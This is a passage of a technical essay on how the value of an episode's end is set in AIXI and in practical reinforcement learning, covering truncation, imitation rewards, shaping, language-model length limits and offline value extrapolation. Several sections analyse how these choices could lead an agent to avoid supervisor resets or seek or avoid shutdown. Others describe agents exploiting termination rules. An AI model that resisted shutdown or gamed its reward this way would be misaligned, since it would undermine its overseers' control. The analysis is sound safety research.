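Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment shows how much can depend on the rule. Action 1 gives a safe reward of 1, and action 2 gives a risky reward of 2. Under the death reading, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter also observe that the Choquet integral values action 2 at more than 2/3, but they don't give the number. The values for the worst-case rule and for normalisation are calculated here from their definitions.

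Let V be the worst-case value of always choosing action 2. With probability 1/2, the agent receives a reward of 2 with weight 1/2, which contributes 1. It then faces the same problem with all weights halved, which is worth V/2. The other half of the probability goes to the worst continuation. Since the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, this continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step from the current one onwards, for a total value of 1. So V = ½(1 + V/2) + ½ × 1, which gives V = 4/3.

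Under normalisation, the reward of 2 is certain at every step, so always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Worst continuation, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Worst continuation, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
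| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The agent's beliefs about percepts are the same in every row, but its preferred action changes. In the third row, adding 0 to the list of possible rewards makes the agent avoid action 2, although no action in this environment gives a reward of 0. If the lowest reward on the list is m, the worst-case value of action 2 is 2(1 + m)/3, which is greater than 1 only if m is above 1/2. A designer who adds a reward to the list "just in case" could therefore change what the agent does without changing the environment.

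The worst-case rule removes one oddity of the death reading, under which adding a constant to all rewards can change the preferred action. Subtracting 1 from both rewards in the perilous environment makes the reward 0 for action 1 and 1 for action 2. Always choosing action 1 is then worth 0, and always choosing action 2 is worth 1/3 under both the death reading and the worst-case rule. This reverses the preference under the death reading. Under the worst-case rule, action 2 still leads by 1/3, as it did before the subtraction. Each compatible distribution is complete, so the agent receives the constant at every step whichever distribution is worst.

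The two rules differ only in where they put the zero of the reward scale. The death reading leaves it where the designer happened to put it, and the worst-case rule moves it to the lowest possible reward. For the sorting robot with 2 subtracted from every reward, the possible rewards are −1 and −2. Under the worst-case rule, cutting the power is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20 and sorting is worth −10, so the robot keeps sorting. The proposal to make an AI system destroy itself by giving it only negative rewards would fail with an agent that follows the worst-case rule.

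Either misinterpretation can reduce the agent's reward. If half the interactions end, an agent that always chooses action 2 collects 2/3 on average and gives up 1/3. If the gap instead represents an ordinary continuation that yields 2, an agent that always chooses action 1 gives up 1. An agent could also assign probability q to the first interpretation and 1 − q to the second. Always choosing action 2 would then be worth 2q/3 + 2(1 − q), which is more than always choosing action 1 if q is below 3/4.

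### Utilities for histories that end

Wyeth and Hutter mainly want to let AIXI pursue goals other than reward, so they replace the return with a utility function that assigns a number to each whole history. Anyone who accepts the death reading must then assign utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones. The standard value function gives a finite history the sum of the discounted rewards received before it ends, but a designer could choose differently. For example, a robot's history that ends with a tidy workshop could have a higher utility than one that ends with parts all over the floor, even if the rewards were the same in both.

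Under the ignorance reading, the designer only needs to assign utilities to infinite histories. The worst-case rule then gives each finite history the utility of its worst infinite continuation, or the greatest lower bound if there is no worst one. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals an ordinary expected utility that uses these values for the finite histories. One can therefore describe the same agent as a pessimist with imprecise beliefs or as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that thinks history might end.

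When rewards are negative, the Choquet integral can't reproduce the higher utility that the standard sum gives to a history that ends early. A history that stops at step 40, for example, avoids all later losses, so the standard sum ranks it above its worst continuation.

Some utility functions have no best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent receives a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t at the first step t when it takes a certain action. The agent can always get a larger reward by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever. Their proof that a best policy exists therefore requires the utility function to be continuous, meaning roughly that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility.

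This condition also restricts the utility of histories that end. A history that ends very late must have nearly the same utility as an infinite history that matches it up to that point. A penalty for ending that shrinks with the discount would satisfy the condition, but a fixed penalty of 100, however late the end comes, would violate it, and the guarantee would not apply to the agent.

### Whether ignorance justifies pessimism

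Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. An optimist could use the upper end of the same range, which is 0.8 for the robot's next part when the tray is worth 1 and the floor is worth 0. They suggest one might instead look for a philosophically justified normalisation, and describe their analysis as exploratory.

One reason for some pessimism about missing probability is that an agent can only steer towards outcomes it can predict. The outcomes it can't predict will probably be about average, and so worse than what it could have achieved by planning. This supports giving the missing probability an average value rather than the lowest one. Pessimism is also useful when an agent learns from fixed data and can't test its guesses about untried actions, but this only justifies caution about estimates and doesn't explain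 what missing probability means.

Wyeth is a little more favourable to pessimism in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post announcing an updated version of the paper. Wyeth presents the results on how hard the value function is to compute as one line of evidence that pessimism may be a natural response to ignorance, but adds that the implications need further study.

### What the change does to computability

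A program can approximate the probabilities in AIXI's mixture from below. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can approximate the worst-case value in the same way if the utility function is non-negative and continuous and can itself be approximated from below. The Choquet integral adds up the probabilities of reaching utility thresholds, so the estimate of the value rises as the estimates of those probabilities rise.

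Reading missing probability as death requires the probability that a history ends at exactly a given point, which is the probability of reaching that point minus the total probability of all the ways to continue. A program can approximate both numbers from below, but their difference may go up or down as the estimates improve. This problem disappears with non-negative rewards that include 0, because the ordinary value function then equals the Choquet integral, but it generally remains with negative rewards.

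Normalisation also makes computation harder. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the normalised version of Solomonoff's mixture is only "limit computable". A program can produce estimates that eventually approach the right number, but they may rise and fall before then, and nobody can tell when they have become accurate. A more thorough fix would remove the contribution of every program that ever stops, including those still making predictions now. Leike and Hutter prove that, for some choices of the universal machine that runs the programs, the result isn't even limit computable.

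The practical gain from the worst-case rule is modest so far. Known methods for approximating AIXI require only limit computability, so the stronger property doesn't directly improve them. Updating on observed percepts also often destroys that property. Sterkenburg questions whether computability should matter this much. If we are willing to use a predictor that no program can compute, we could mix all the computable distributions that are already complete. That mixture also learns every computable pattern, and it has no missing probability to interpret.

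## How training code sets the value of an episode's end

The value AIXI assigns to an ending follows from a definition, whereas the value a trained agent assigns usually comes from one term in the training code. The engineer who wrote that term may never have thought of it as a claim about value.

### Termination and truncation

Many learning algorithms don't wait for a whole return before they update a value estimate. After each step they take the reward r and their current estimate for the next state, and compute a target:

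target = r + γV(next state)

Here γ is the discount factor. The algorithm then moves its estimate for the previous state a little towards the target. Using one estimate to help update another is called bootstrapping.

When an episode ends in a terminal state, the code drops γV(next state) from the target, leaving just r. A common way to do this is to multiply that term by 1 − d, where d is a flag that equals 1 at the end of an episode and 0 at every other step. This gives everything after the end a value of 0, without anyone having to specify that 0 as a reward. The code ignores V's output for the final observation.

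Suppose the sorting robot earns 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, so that V = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The simulator stops after 200 steps because an engineer set a time limit. The robot is at the same bench and sees the same thing however the code labels the stop, but the label changes the target for the last step. The target is 1 if the code labels the stop as a termination. If the code labels it as a truncation, the target also includes the discounted value of the next state, which makes it 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

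The robot can't see the clock either, so the label affects its estimate for the bench as a whole. The termination label removes the second term from one target in 200, so the estimate settles at about 67, the solution to V = 1 + 0.995 × 0.99V. With a reward of −1 per step, the same label would raise the estimate from −100 to about −67.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. In the first, the task itself ends at the limit, so the time remaining is part of the state and the agent needs it as an input. In the second, the limit exists only during training, to give the agent more varied starting points. The task itself would continue, so the code should keep bootstrapping at the limit.

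One experiment compared three agents in a small grid. Reaching one corner gave a reward of 50 and reaching the opposite corner gave 20. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and every episode stopped after three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time went to the closest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise stayed put. An agent whose code bootstrapped at the time limit learned to head for the corner worth 50. The standard agent, which had neither feature, always headed for the closest goal, even when it didn't have enough time to reach it.

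The standard agent undervalued the cells leading to the larger prize. A cell next to the prize of 50 is worth 49. A cell two moves away should be worth −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5, if the walk can continue. But a third of the updates from that cell happened at the time limit and left out the second term, so its value settled at about 31. Each further move away from the prize removes another third of the value.

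Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, which earns reward for moving forward. Under a 300-step limit, an agent that could see the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end, in what they call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued, but a fall after the limit didn't reduce its reward. When the training code bootstrapped at the limit, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. Probably few engineers who set a time limit expect it to affect whether the robot learns to land safely.

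A wrong label also does more harm when an agent learns from stored experience. Timeouts happen in different places as the agent's behaviour changes, so old records of where an episode "ended" go out of date. In a grid task with a 200-step limit, Pardo and colleagues found that enlarging the store of old experience badly hurt the standard agent but made almost no difference to one that bootstrapped at timeouts. A fixed dataset can contain the same error if whoever recorded it cut the trajectories short.

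Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping after any early stop that the environment itself didn't cause. Under that rule, a supervisor's reset of the sorting robot during training counts as a truncation, so the bench keeps its value of 100. If the code recorded the reset as a termination, training would favor avoiding it, at least while the robot's rewards were positive.

### Learned rewards and the zero at the end

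The zero at the end of an episode matters more when no person chose the other rewards. In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. One popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a network called a discriminator to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. The discriminator outputs a number D, which is close to 1 for a step that looks like the expert's, and the agent gets reward for steps with a high D.

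Two common formulas turn D into a reward: −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that both usually come with an implicit reward of 0 after the episode ends. An agent therefore gains by prolonging the episode under the first formula and by ending it early under the second. Subtracting a constant from AIXI's rewards has the same effect, but here an engineer sets the sign by choosing the formula.

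The paper's smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal, and the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The discriminator's rewards for these two steps are about 0.3 and 0.477, and stepping back from state 2 to state 1 earns about 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477, or about 0.77. An agent that goes back once before finishing collects the 0.3 reward twice, so its longer route is worth more than the expert's, at about 1.06.

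Kostrikov and colleagues then tested how much an always-positive reward could achieve without imitation. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every step, so it carried no information about the expert. The agent still scored around 1,000 on Hopper, about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright keeps the episode going and every extra step earned the same positive reward. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything from the expert.

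The same formula failed completely on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm, given 600 human demonstrations, had to touch a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can give positive or negative rewards, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative. Agents then commonly learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

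Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by no longer assuming that the end is worth 0. They add an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, like the death state in the AIXI proof, and mark it with an extra input. The discriminator is trained on this state in both the expert's recordings and the agent's, so it learns a reward for it as it does for any other state. With this change, the agent quickly learned the arm tasks from the human demonstrations. The value of the end now depends on whether the expert's episodes ended in similar circumstances, which seems more sensible than having it depend on the choice of logarithm.

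### Shaping rewards at terminal states

Designers often add small rewards as hints, for instance for getting closer to a goal. This practice is called reward shaping, and it can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of hint that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds this reward to each move:

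F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

They also proved that any other added reward may change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the task.

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), because the potentials (Φ) of the states in between cancel. The agent can't affect the first state's potential, but it can affect which state comes last and when, so the γᵀΦ(last state) term can change its choice. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore requires a potential of zero at terminal states.

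Suppose the robot can leave the workshop by either of two doors, and both end the episode after one step. The left door gives a reward of 10 and the right door gives 5. The designer assigns the right door a potential of 8, because it is near the charging station, and sets all other potentials to 0. The left door is still worth 10, but the right door is now worth 5 + 0.99 × 8, or about 12.9, so the robot takes the worse exit.

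Even when every exit has the same potential, the robot has a reason to hurry, because a potential of 8 adds about 7.9 if the robot leaves after one step but only 2.9 after a hundred. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell still holds. If the robot stayed in an absorbing state forever, the hints there would add up to −Φ and cancel the bonus exactly, but the code stops before counting them.

At a truncation, by contrast, the code should leave the potential in place. The bootstrapped estimate for the next state is already lower by Φ(next state), so the potential cancels that reduction. An engineer who sets the potential to zero at both kinds of ending will distort the values at every time limit.

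### Searching past the end of a game

Some agents plan by predicting future moves, and may predict moves after the game is over. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, avoids this because its simulator contains the rules. When its search reaches a finished game, it stops and uses the simulator's result.

DeepMind's later program MuZero searches without using the game's rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that it learns a network that predicts what follows each move, and that the search can continue past the end of a game. During training, the code treats the end as an absorbing state, so that the network should keep predicting the same value after it. In a board game, that value is the predicted result, so a won game should still be valued as a win, not as 0, however far the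 search continues past the end.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, tested MuZero's value predictions past the end of the game in Gomoku, where five stones in a row win. In one search tree, White completed a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black. They then ran the network for 100 imaginary steps past the end of each of 500 games, and the values stayed accurate for about 10 steps.

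The network's value is reliable for only 10 steps after the game ends, even though the result can't change. This is still further than the five steps for which the network was unrolled at a time in training. The absorbing state gives the network correct targets for a short stretch after the end, and later values depend on how the network generalises.

### When a language model runs out of room

The same question about time limits arises in reinforcement learning on language models. The model produces a response one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the episode ends when it produces an end marker. The length of an episode therefore depends on the policy, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes. Engineers also set a maximum length, because long responses take more compute. Reaching this limit is a truncation, since the model could have continued.

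The usual remedy for a truncation, keeping the second term, is often unavailable because a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has no value function to supply that term. GRPO samples several responses to the same question and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

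Suppose a model gives four responses to a maths question, one correct, two wrong and one cut off. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct response an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The model therefore learns to avoid being cut off as much as being wrong.

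The engineer can instead "mask" the truncated response, which leaves it out of the update. Its advantage is then effectively 0, the same as for a response with exactly the average reward. The update makes the two wrong answers less likely but doesn't penalize the truncated one, so on a question the model usually gets wrong, running out of room is better than finishing.

*DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, tried both approaches. Its default was to penalise truncated responses, which can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. Masking them raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. A graded penalty, added later, raised the score from 38 to 41. This penalty starts before a response reaches the length limit, growing steadily from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.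 A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

A penalty appears to teach models to finish in time. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses hit the token limit at the start of training, and the share fell as the model adapted. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses this effect deliberately, giving a reward of 1 to answers that are correct and short enough and 0 to all others. But *DLER* (2025) found that tightening the limit from 16,000 tokens to 4,000 raised the average variance of rewards on the same question from 0.29 to 0.4, which biased GRPO's advantages and hurt performance.

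Masking truncated responses removes the pressure to be brief. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, masked different shares of these responses while training models to write code. The more they masked, the faster responses grew towards the length limit. Masking all of them made accuracy rise quickly and then fall. The best final results came from masking a random share of the truncated responses that did not already contain a wrong answer or repeated text.

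Other results for masking are worse. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that masking led to falling rewards and eventually a collapse in training for software agents, although an earlier project, DeepSWE, had recommended it for stability. *SWE-Master* compared masking with a different reward scheme, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of masking. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) explains one failure more clearly. Most of the responses in a training run were long for good reasons, so masking discarded most of the data and learning stalled. Verma's remedy was to raise the length limit. Masking probably does the least harm when truncation is rare, though it also has the least effect then.

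A third option comes close to bootstrapping. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a value network to predict whether a response would end in a correct answer, then froze it and used its predictions as the reward. This method can score an unfinished response by its predicted chance of success. The training limit of 4,096 tokens cut off about half the responses. Nevertheless, when tested with a limit of 12,288 tokens, the resulting model scored higher than one trained under the same short limit with a checker's verdicts as rewards.

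Bootstrapping at a cut-off depends on an accurate estimate, and the network's prediction had to be corrected before it could be used. The network gave longer responses lower scores even when they were equally correct, and a model rewarded with the raw score stopped reasoning. Li, Li and colleagues subtracted the effect of length and converted the score to pass or fail.

### Crashes in training and power cuts in use

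When a language model trains by using a computer, an episode can also end unexpectedly because a server runs out of memory or loses its connection. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that, in an audit of early training runs, roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the test computer rather than the model. Repairs later brought the rate of faulty feedback below 2%.

If the code scores such a crash as a failure, the model learns to avoid whatever it was doing at the time. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes this problem and masks the affected runs. *ClawGym II* (2026) discards runs in which the test computer explicitly fails.

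Discarding crashed runs is safe only if the model didn't cause the crashes. Suppose one command crashes the server in half of its runs and solves the task in 80% of the rest, while another never crashes it and solves the task in 60% of runs. If the code drops every crashed run, the first command appears better because its measured success rate is 80%, although it solves the task in only 40% of all runs. This is the same error as rescaling AIXI's probabilities after a dangerous action, because both calculations include only the cases in which the agent survives.

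*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) separates crashes by cause. A run that times out because the model wrote an infinite loop gets a reward of 0, like a wrong answer, but the training code drops a run that fails because of the server. The learning algorithm could not distinguish the two causes using only a pass-or-fail reward. The paper concedes that the separation can't be exact when the model runs arbitrary code on the same system that has to determine the cause of a crash.

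In all these cases, a program is still running after the episode ends and can record what happened. It can set a target of 1 or 100, apply a penalty, or discard the run. A real power cut during deployment leaves no such record. Many deployed agents no longer learn, and if the sorting robot does still learn on its own computer, the cut stops the program that would have calculated the update. The cut leaves the robot's parameters unchanged, so the cut itself can't teach the robot to seek or avoid the next one.

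The rules for recorded endings can still influence what the robot does beforehand. If its simulator had a lever that ended the episode with no reward, training would have pushed the estimate for pulling it towards 0, and the network would probably give a similar estimate for a real lever that looked the same. If the simulator had no lever, the network will still output an estimate for pulling a real one, but that estimate won't come from any rule about endings.

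## What learned value functions estimate for unseen states and actions

The simplest learning programs keep a table with one Q entry for each pair of state and action, so the estimate for a lever the robot has never pulled stays at whatever number the programmer set at the start. If a neural network replaces the table, training can change the estimate even for inputs that never occur in the data.

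### Unvisited entries in a table

Q-learning, a standard way to fill in such a table, changes an entry only when the agent takes that action in that state. It then moves the entry towards a target:

target = r + γ max Q(next state, a′)

The maximum runs over every action a′ available in the next state, including actions the agent has never tried.

Suppose all entries start at 0. As the sorting robot works, its entry for sorting climbs to 10 and its entry for the lever stays at 0, so it leaves the lever alone. If sorting gives a reward of −1 per step instead, the entry for sorting drops below 0 at the first update, and the lever has the higher entry. AIXI's implicit value for death has the same effect, but this example doesn't assume that the lever is dangerous or that it does anything at all.

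*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that Q-learning from a fixed set of records finds the correct values for an altered MDP. In that MDP, any action missing from the records leads straight to an extra terminal state, and the agent receives a single reward equal to the action's initial value estimate. The programmer chose that estimate, perhaps without thinking about it.

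The starting value also spreads to actions the agent has tried. If every entry starts at 50 and the records contain only sorting, the target for sorting is 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46, because the maximum is the lever's untouched starting value. More records of sorting would leave the entry at 46. A robot that can still act would pull the lever and correct both entries, but a robot limited to old records can't.

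### Extrapolation error

A network doesn't store a separate value for each state and action, so each update for one input also shifts the output for others that the network represents similarly. The estimate for the lever therefore changes during training even though no record includes a lever. Fujimoto and colleagues use the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values that result when a policy selects actions that are rare or absent in the data. Missing data is the main cause, but they name two others. The probabilities of what follows an action may be wrong in the records, and training gives most weight to situations that are common in the records, which may differ from those the new policy encounters.

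A network's value estimates for untried actions can be too high or too low. Suppose three untried actions are each worth 8, and the network's estimates are 5, 8 and 11. The estimates are right on average, but the target uses the maximum, 11, which is an overestimate. Bootstrapping then carries this error back to earlier states. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same explanation of why taking the maximum is dangerous when an agent can't collect new data.

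How much an overestimate for one action can distort the estimates for others depends on how the network links the actions. Suppose sorting is truly worth 10, and the robot's network overestimates the value of throwing the part across the room, which the robot has never tried. The table shows how repeated updates affect the estimate for sorting under three invented assumptions about how the actions are linked.

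| Estimate for throwing | Final estimate for sorting |
|---|---|
| Stays at 14 | 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6 |
| Stays 4 above the estimate for sorting | 46 |
| Stays 20% above the estimate for sorting | Grows without limit |

In the second row, the estimate q for sorting must satisfy q = 1 + 0.9(q + 4), which gives q = 46. In the third row, each update replaces q with 1 + 0.9 × 1.2q, or 1 + 1.08q, which is always larger than q. All of these results can occur even when every record is accurate.

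Fujimoto and colleagues observed this kind of growth in Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains an actor to choose the actions its critic rates most highly. In one experiment, two DDPG agents learned at the same time from the same records, but only one controlled the robot and so produced the records. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. When the agent in control overestimates an action, it tries the action and the new record lowers the estimate. The second agent overestimates different actions, and because neither agent tries them, no new record corrects those estimates.

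An agent trained on a million steps of deliberately noisy behaviour, which gave it more varied data, still had very unstable value estimates and performed poorly. An agent trained on a million steps from an expert did no better, because it soon switched to actions that the expert had never taken and whose values its critic overestimated.

To limit errors in value estimates for unseen actions, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) trains a second network to propose actions that resemble the recorded ones, and lets the critic choose only among those, with small adjustments. BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data in every task tested. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that a version of BCQ did best on several Atari games, and that the algorithms with the strongest results also had stable value estimates.

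The restriction to recorded actions has a theoretical basis. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a deterministic MDP, the records determine a policy's value for every possible reward function only if they contain every action the policy takes in the states it visits. The records need not contain the policy's whole trajectory in one piece. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), methods that exploit the Markov property have guarantees as long as the data cover the states and actions along the way. If an action is missing from the data, a better network can't recover its value from them and can only make a different guess.

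*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) aims to make a value function's guesses about unrecorded actions flatten or fall beyond the edge of the recorded ones, so that the highest estimate always lies within the data. The method scales up the rewards and normalises the signals inside the network, so that raising the estimate for a recorded action has less effect on the estimates for dissimilar ones. It also penalises infeasible actions directly.

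### Drift towards the average

When an agent meets a green room or a shutdown message on a screen, the state itself is unfamiliar. There is evidence that networks' outputs are more predictable for unfamiliar states than for unfamiliar actions. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's outputs often move towards one constant as its inputs become less like the training data. That constant is close to the "optimal constant solution", the single output that would give the lowest average training error if the network had to ignore its input.

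They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on changed inputs, such as noisy or blurred images, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a separate classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The better the classifier did, the closer the networks' outputs generally were to the constant. This held for three ways of measuring error and two different network designs.

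Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming signal by learned weights and adds fixed numbers called biases, which don't depend on the input. Training shapes the weights to respond strongly to the few patterns that matter in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases account for most of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated the networks' output from the biases alone, starting from a late layer, and found that it closely matched the optimal constant.

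They also prove part of this for a simplified kind of deep network. Training pushes each layer towards responding to a single direction in its input, and if a signal misses that direction at any layer, it nearly vanishes. The network's final bias depends on the labels of the training examples that are hardest to classify, so it approximates the optimal constant only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the rest.

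For a network trained by squared error, the optimal constant prediction is the average label, because the constant c that minimises Σ(c − yᵢ)² over labels y₁ to yₙ must satisfy Σ(c − yᵢ) = 0. A value network's labels are its training targets, so if it predicts this constant for unfamiliar inputs, it would give a shutdown screen it had never seen roughly the average value of the situations it met in training.

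This is an inference, because Kang and colleagues studied supervised learning, in which the labels don't change. In value learning, the targets include the network's own estimates, which change during training. Kang and colleagues list Q-learning among the subjects for further work.

If the inference is right, the robot would value the shutdown screen well above 0. Suppose it spent 80% of its training at the bench, worth 10, and 20% in the far corner, worth 5. The average is 9, so an action that leads to the screen and gives no reward on the way would be worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. That is less than sorting at the bench but more than anything available in the corner, so a robot that could foresee the screen would avoid it when at the bench and seek it when in the corner.

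Subtracting 2 from every reward wouldn't change how the action leading to the screen ranks. All the values, including the average, would drop by 20. The action's value would fall from 8.1 to −11.9, which is still between −10 for the bench and −15 for the corner. When the end had a fixed value of 0, the same subtraction made cutting the power the best option.

In the paper's closest experiment to a value network, a network predicts rewards. Given a picture, it estimates the reward for naming each of ten classes and for abstaining. A correct name earns 1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0. The average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so an agent whose estimates matched the averages would abstain. As Kang and colleagues added noise to the pictures, the estimates moved towards these averages and the agent abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, trained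 without abstention as a correct answer, kept naming classes however unfamiliar the pictures became.

The agent's caution here comes from the reward table. If naming a class had earned a reward of 1 even when the name was wrong, the same drift would have led the agent to name a class every time. A Q-network with one output per action might similarly choose the action with the highest average value in its training data, whatever is on the screen.

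Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Images altered to fool a network produced stronger internal signals than normal ones, and the outputs moved away from the constant. A network trained to guess people's ages behaved as expected on blurred faces but not on faces with scattered bright and dark pixels, for which it predicted higher ages. The researchers suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The direction in which a shutdown screen would shift a value network's estimate probably also depends on whether the screen contains something the network associates with high or low value.

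Kang and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from earlier studies in which networks gave confident wrong answers to unfamiliar inputs. One is a 2019 paper by Matthias Hein and colleagues on ReLU networks, a very common type. The output of these networks is made of straight-line pieces. Far enough out in any direction, it follows a single straight line, which rises or falls forever unless it is level. The two results are compatible, because blurring an image or turning it into a sketch doesn't make its pixel values extremely large.

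The runaway estimates in Hopper seem harder to reconcile with the drift towards a constant, because they came from value networks. But that drift is claimed for inputs with very many dimensions, such as images and text, whereas Hopper's network receives a short list of joint positions, speeds and motor commands. The actor in DDPG also searches for actions with high estimates, much as an attacker searches for an image that fools a classifier. An average value is a reasonable guess for an unfamiliar input that turns up by chance, but not for one the agent selected because its estimate is high.

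### Optimism and pessimism by design

Designers can also choose the value of unknown states instead of leaving it to the network. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) considers an agent that reaches a state it didn't know existed, and sets that state's initial value to the average estimate over the states the agent already knows. This is a deliberate version of the drift that Kang and colleagues observed. Scaling the average down, even slightly, can make the initial value too low. If every action gives a reward of 1 and H steps remain, every state has a true value of H. The average estimate is at most H, so multiplying it by any factor below 1 undervalues the new state.

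An agent that learns by exploring may never correct an estimate that is too low, because it may avoid the action that would reveal the error. Many exploring agents therefore use optimistic estimates. The algorithm R-max assumes that any action it has tried fewer than a set number of times earns the highest possible reward forever. If the highest reward in the workshop is 2 per step, R-max values the untried lever at 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and sorting at 10, so the robot pulls the lever.

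For most untried actions the mistake is temporary, because each attempt adds to the count. A lever that cuts the power may be an exception. If the robot's computer loses power before saving the attempt, the count is still zero after a restart, and the lever's estimated value is again 20.

This kind of optimism doesn't help an agent that learns only from a fixed dataset, since the agent can't collect the data that would correct it. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes optimism as the standard strategy for agents that can explore, and pessimism as the design principle for learning from a fixed dataset, which is called offline reinforcement learning. A pessimistic algorithm subtracts a penalty from each estimate, and the penalty is larger where the data are less informative.

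Suppose a pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty of 4/√n from the estimated value of an action with n records. Sorting has 400 records and an estimated value of 10, and a new way of gripping has 4 records and an estimated value of 11. The penalties are 0.2 and 2, so the agent compares 9.8 with 9 and keeps sorting. An optimistic agent that adds the same amounts compares 10.2 with 13 and tries the new grip. Because the pessimistic agent keeps sorting, it gathers no more records of the new grip and won't learn whether it is better.

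Conservative Q-learning (CQL) achieves pessimism without counting records. It adds a penalty to the usual training error, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Microgrid Voltage Regulation* (2025) gives as the average, over the states s in the dataset, of

log Σ exp Q(s, a) − (average Q of the recorded actions in s)

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a training penalty equal to the log-sum-exp of the Q-values of all possible actions, minus the average Q-value of the recorded actions. The largest Q-value dominates the first term. Suppose an agent at a bench can sort or pull a lever, and the records contain only sorting. If the network gives sorting a Q-value of 10 and the lever 14, the first term is about 14.02 and the penalty about 4.02. Training then pushes the lever's estimate down and sorting's up. If the lever's estimate is 5, the penalty is only about 0.007 and has almost no effect.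 CQL therefore mainly keeps the lever's estimate below those of the recorded actions, without setting it to any particular low value.

The average in the formula covers only states that occur in the dataset, so CQL lowers the estimate for an untried lever at a familiar bench but does not directly change the estimates for a green room or a shutdown screen. Those estimates still depend on how the network generalises.

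### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

If pessimism makes everything outside the data unattractive, it should influence behaviour even when the rewards are uninformative. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training about 16,000 agents. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then used five algorithms to learn policies from the altered data and scored those policies by the true reward.

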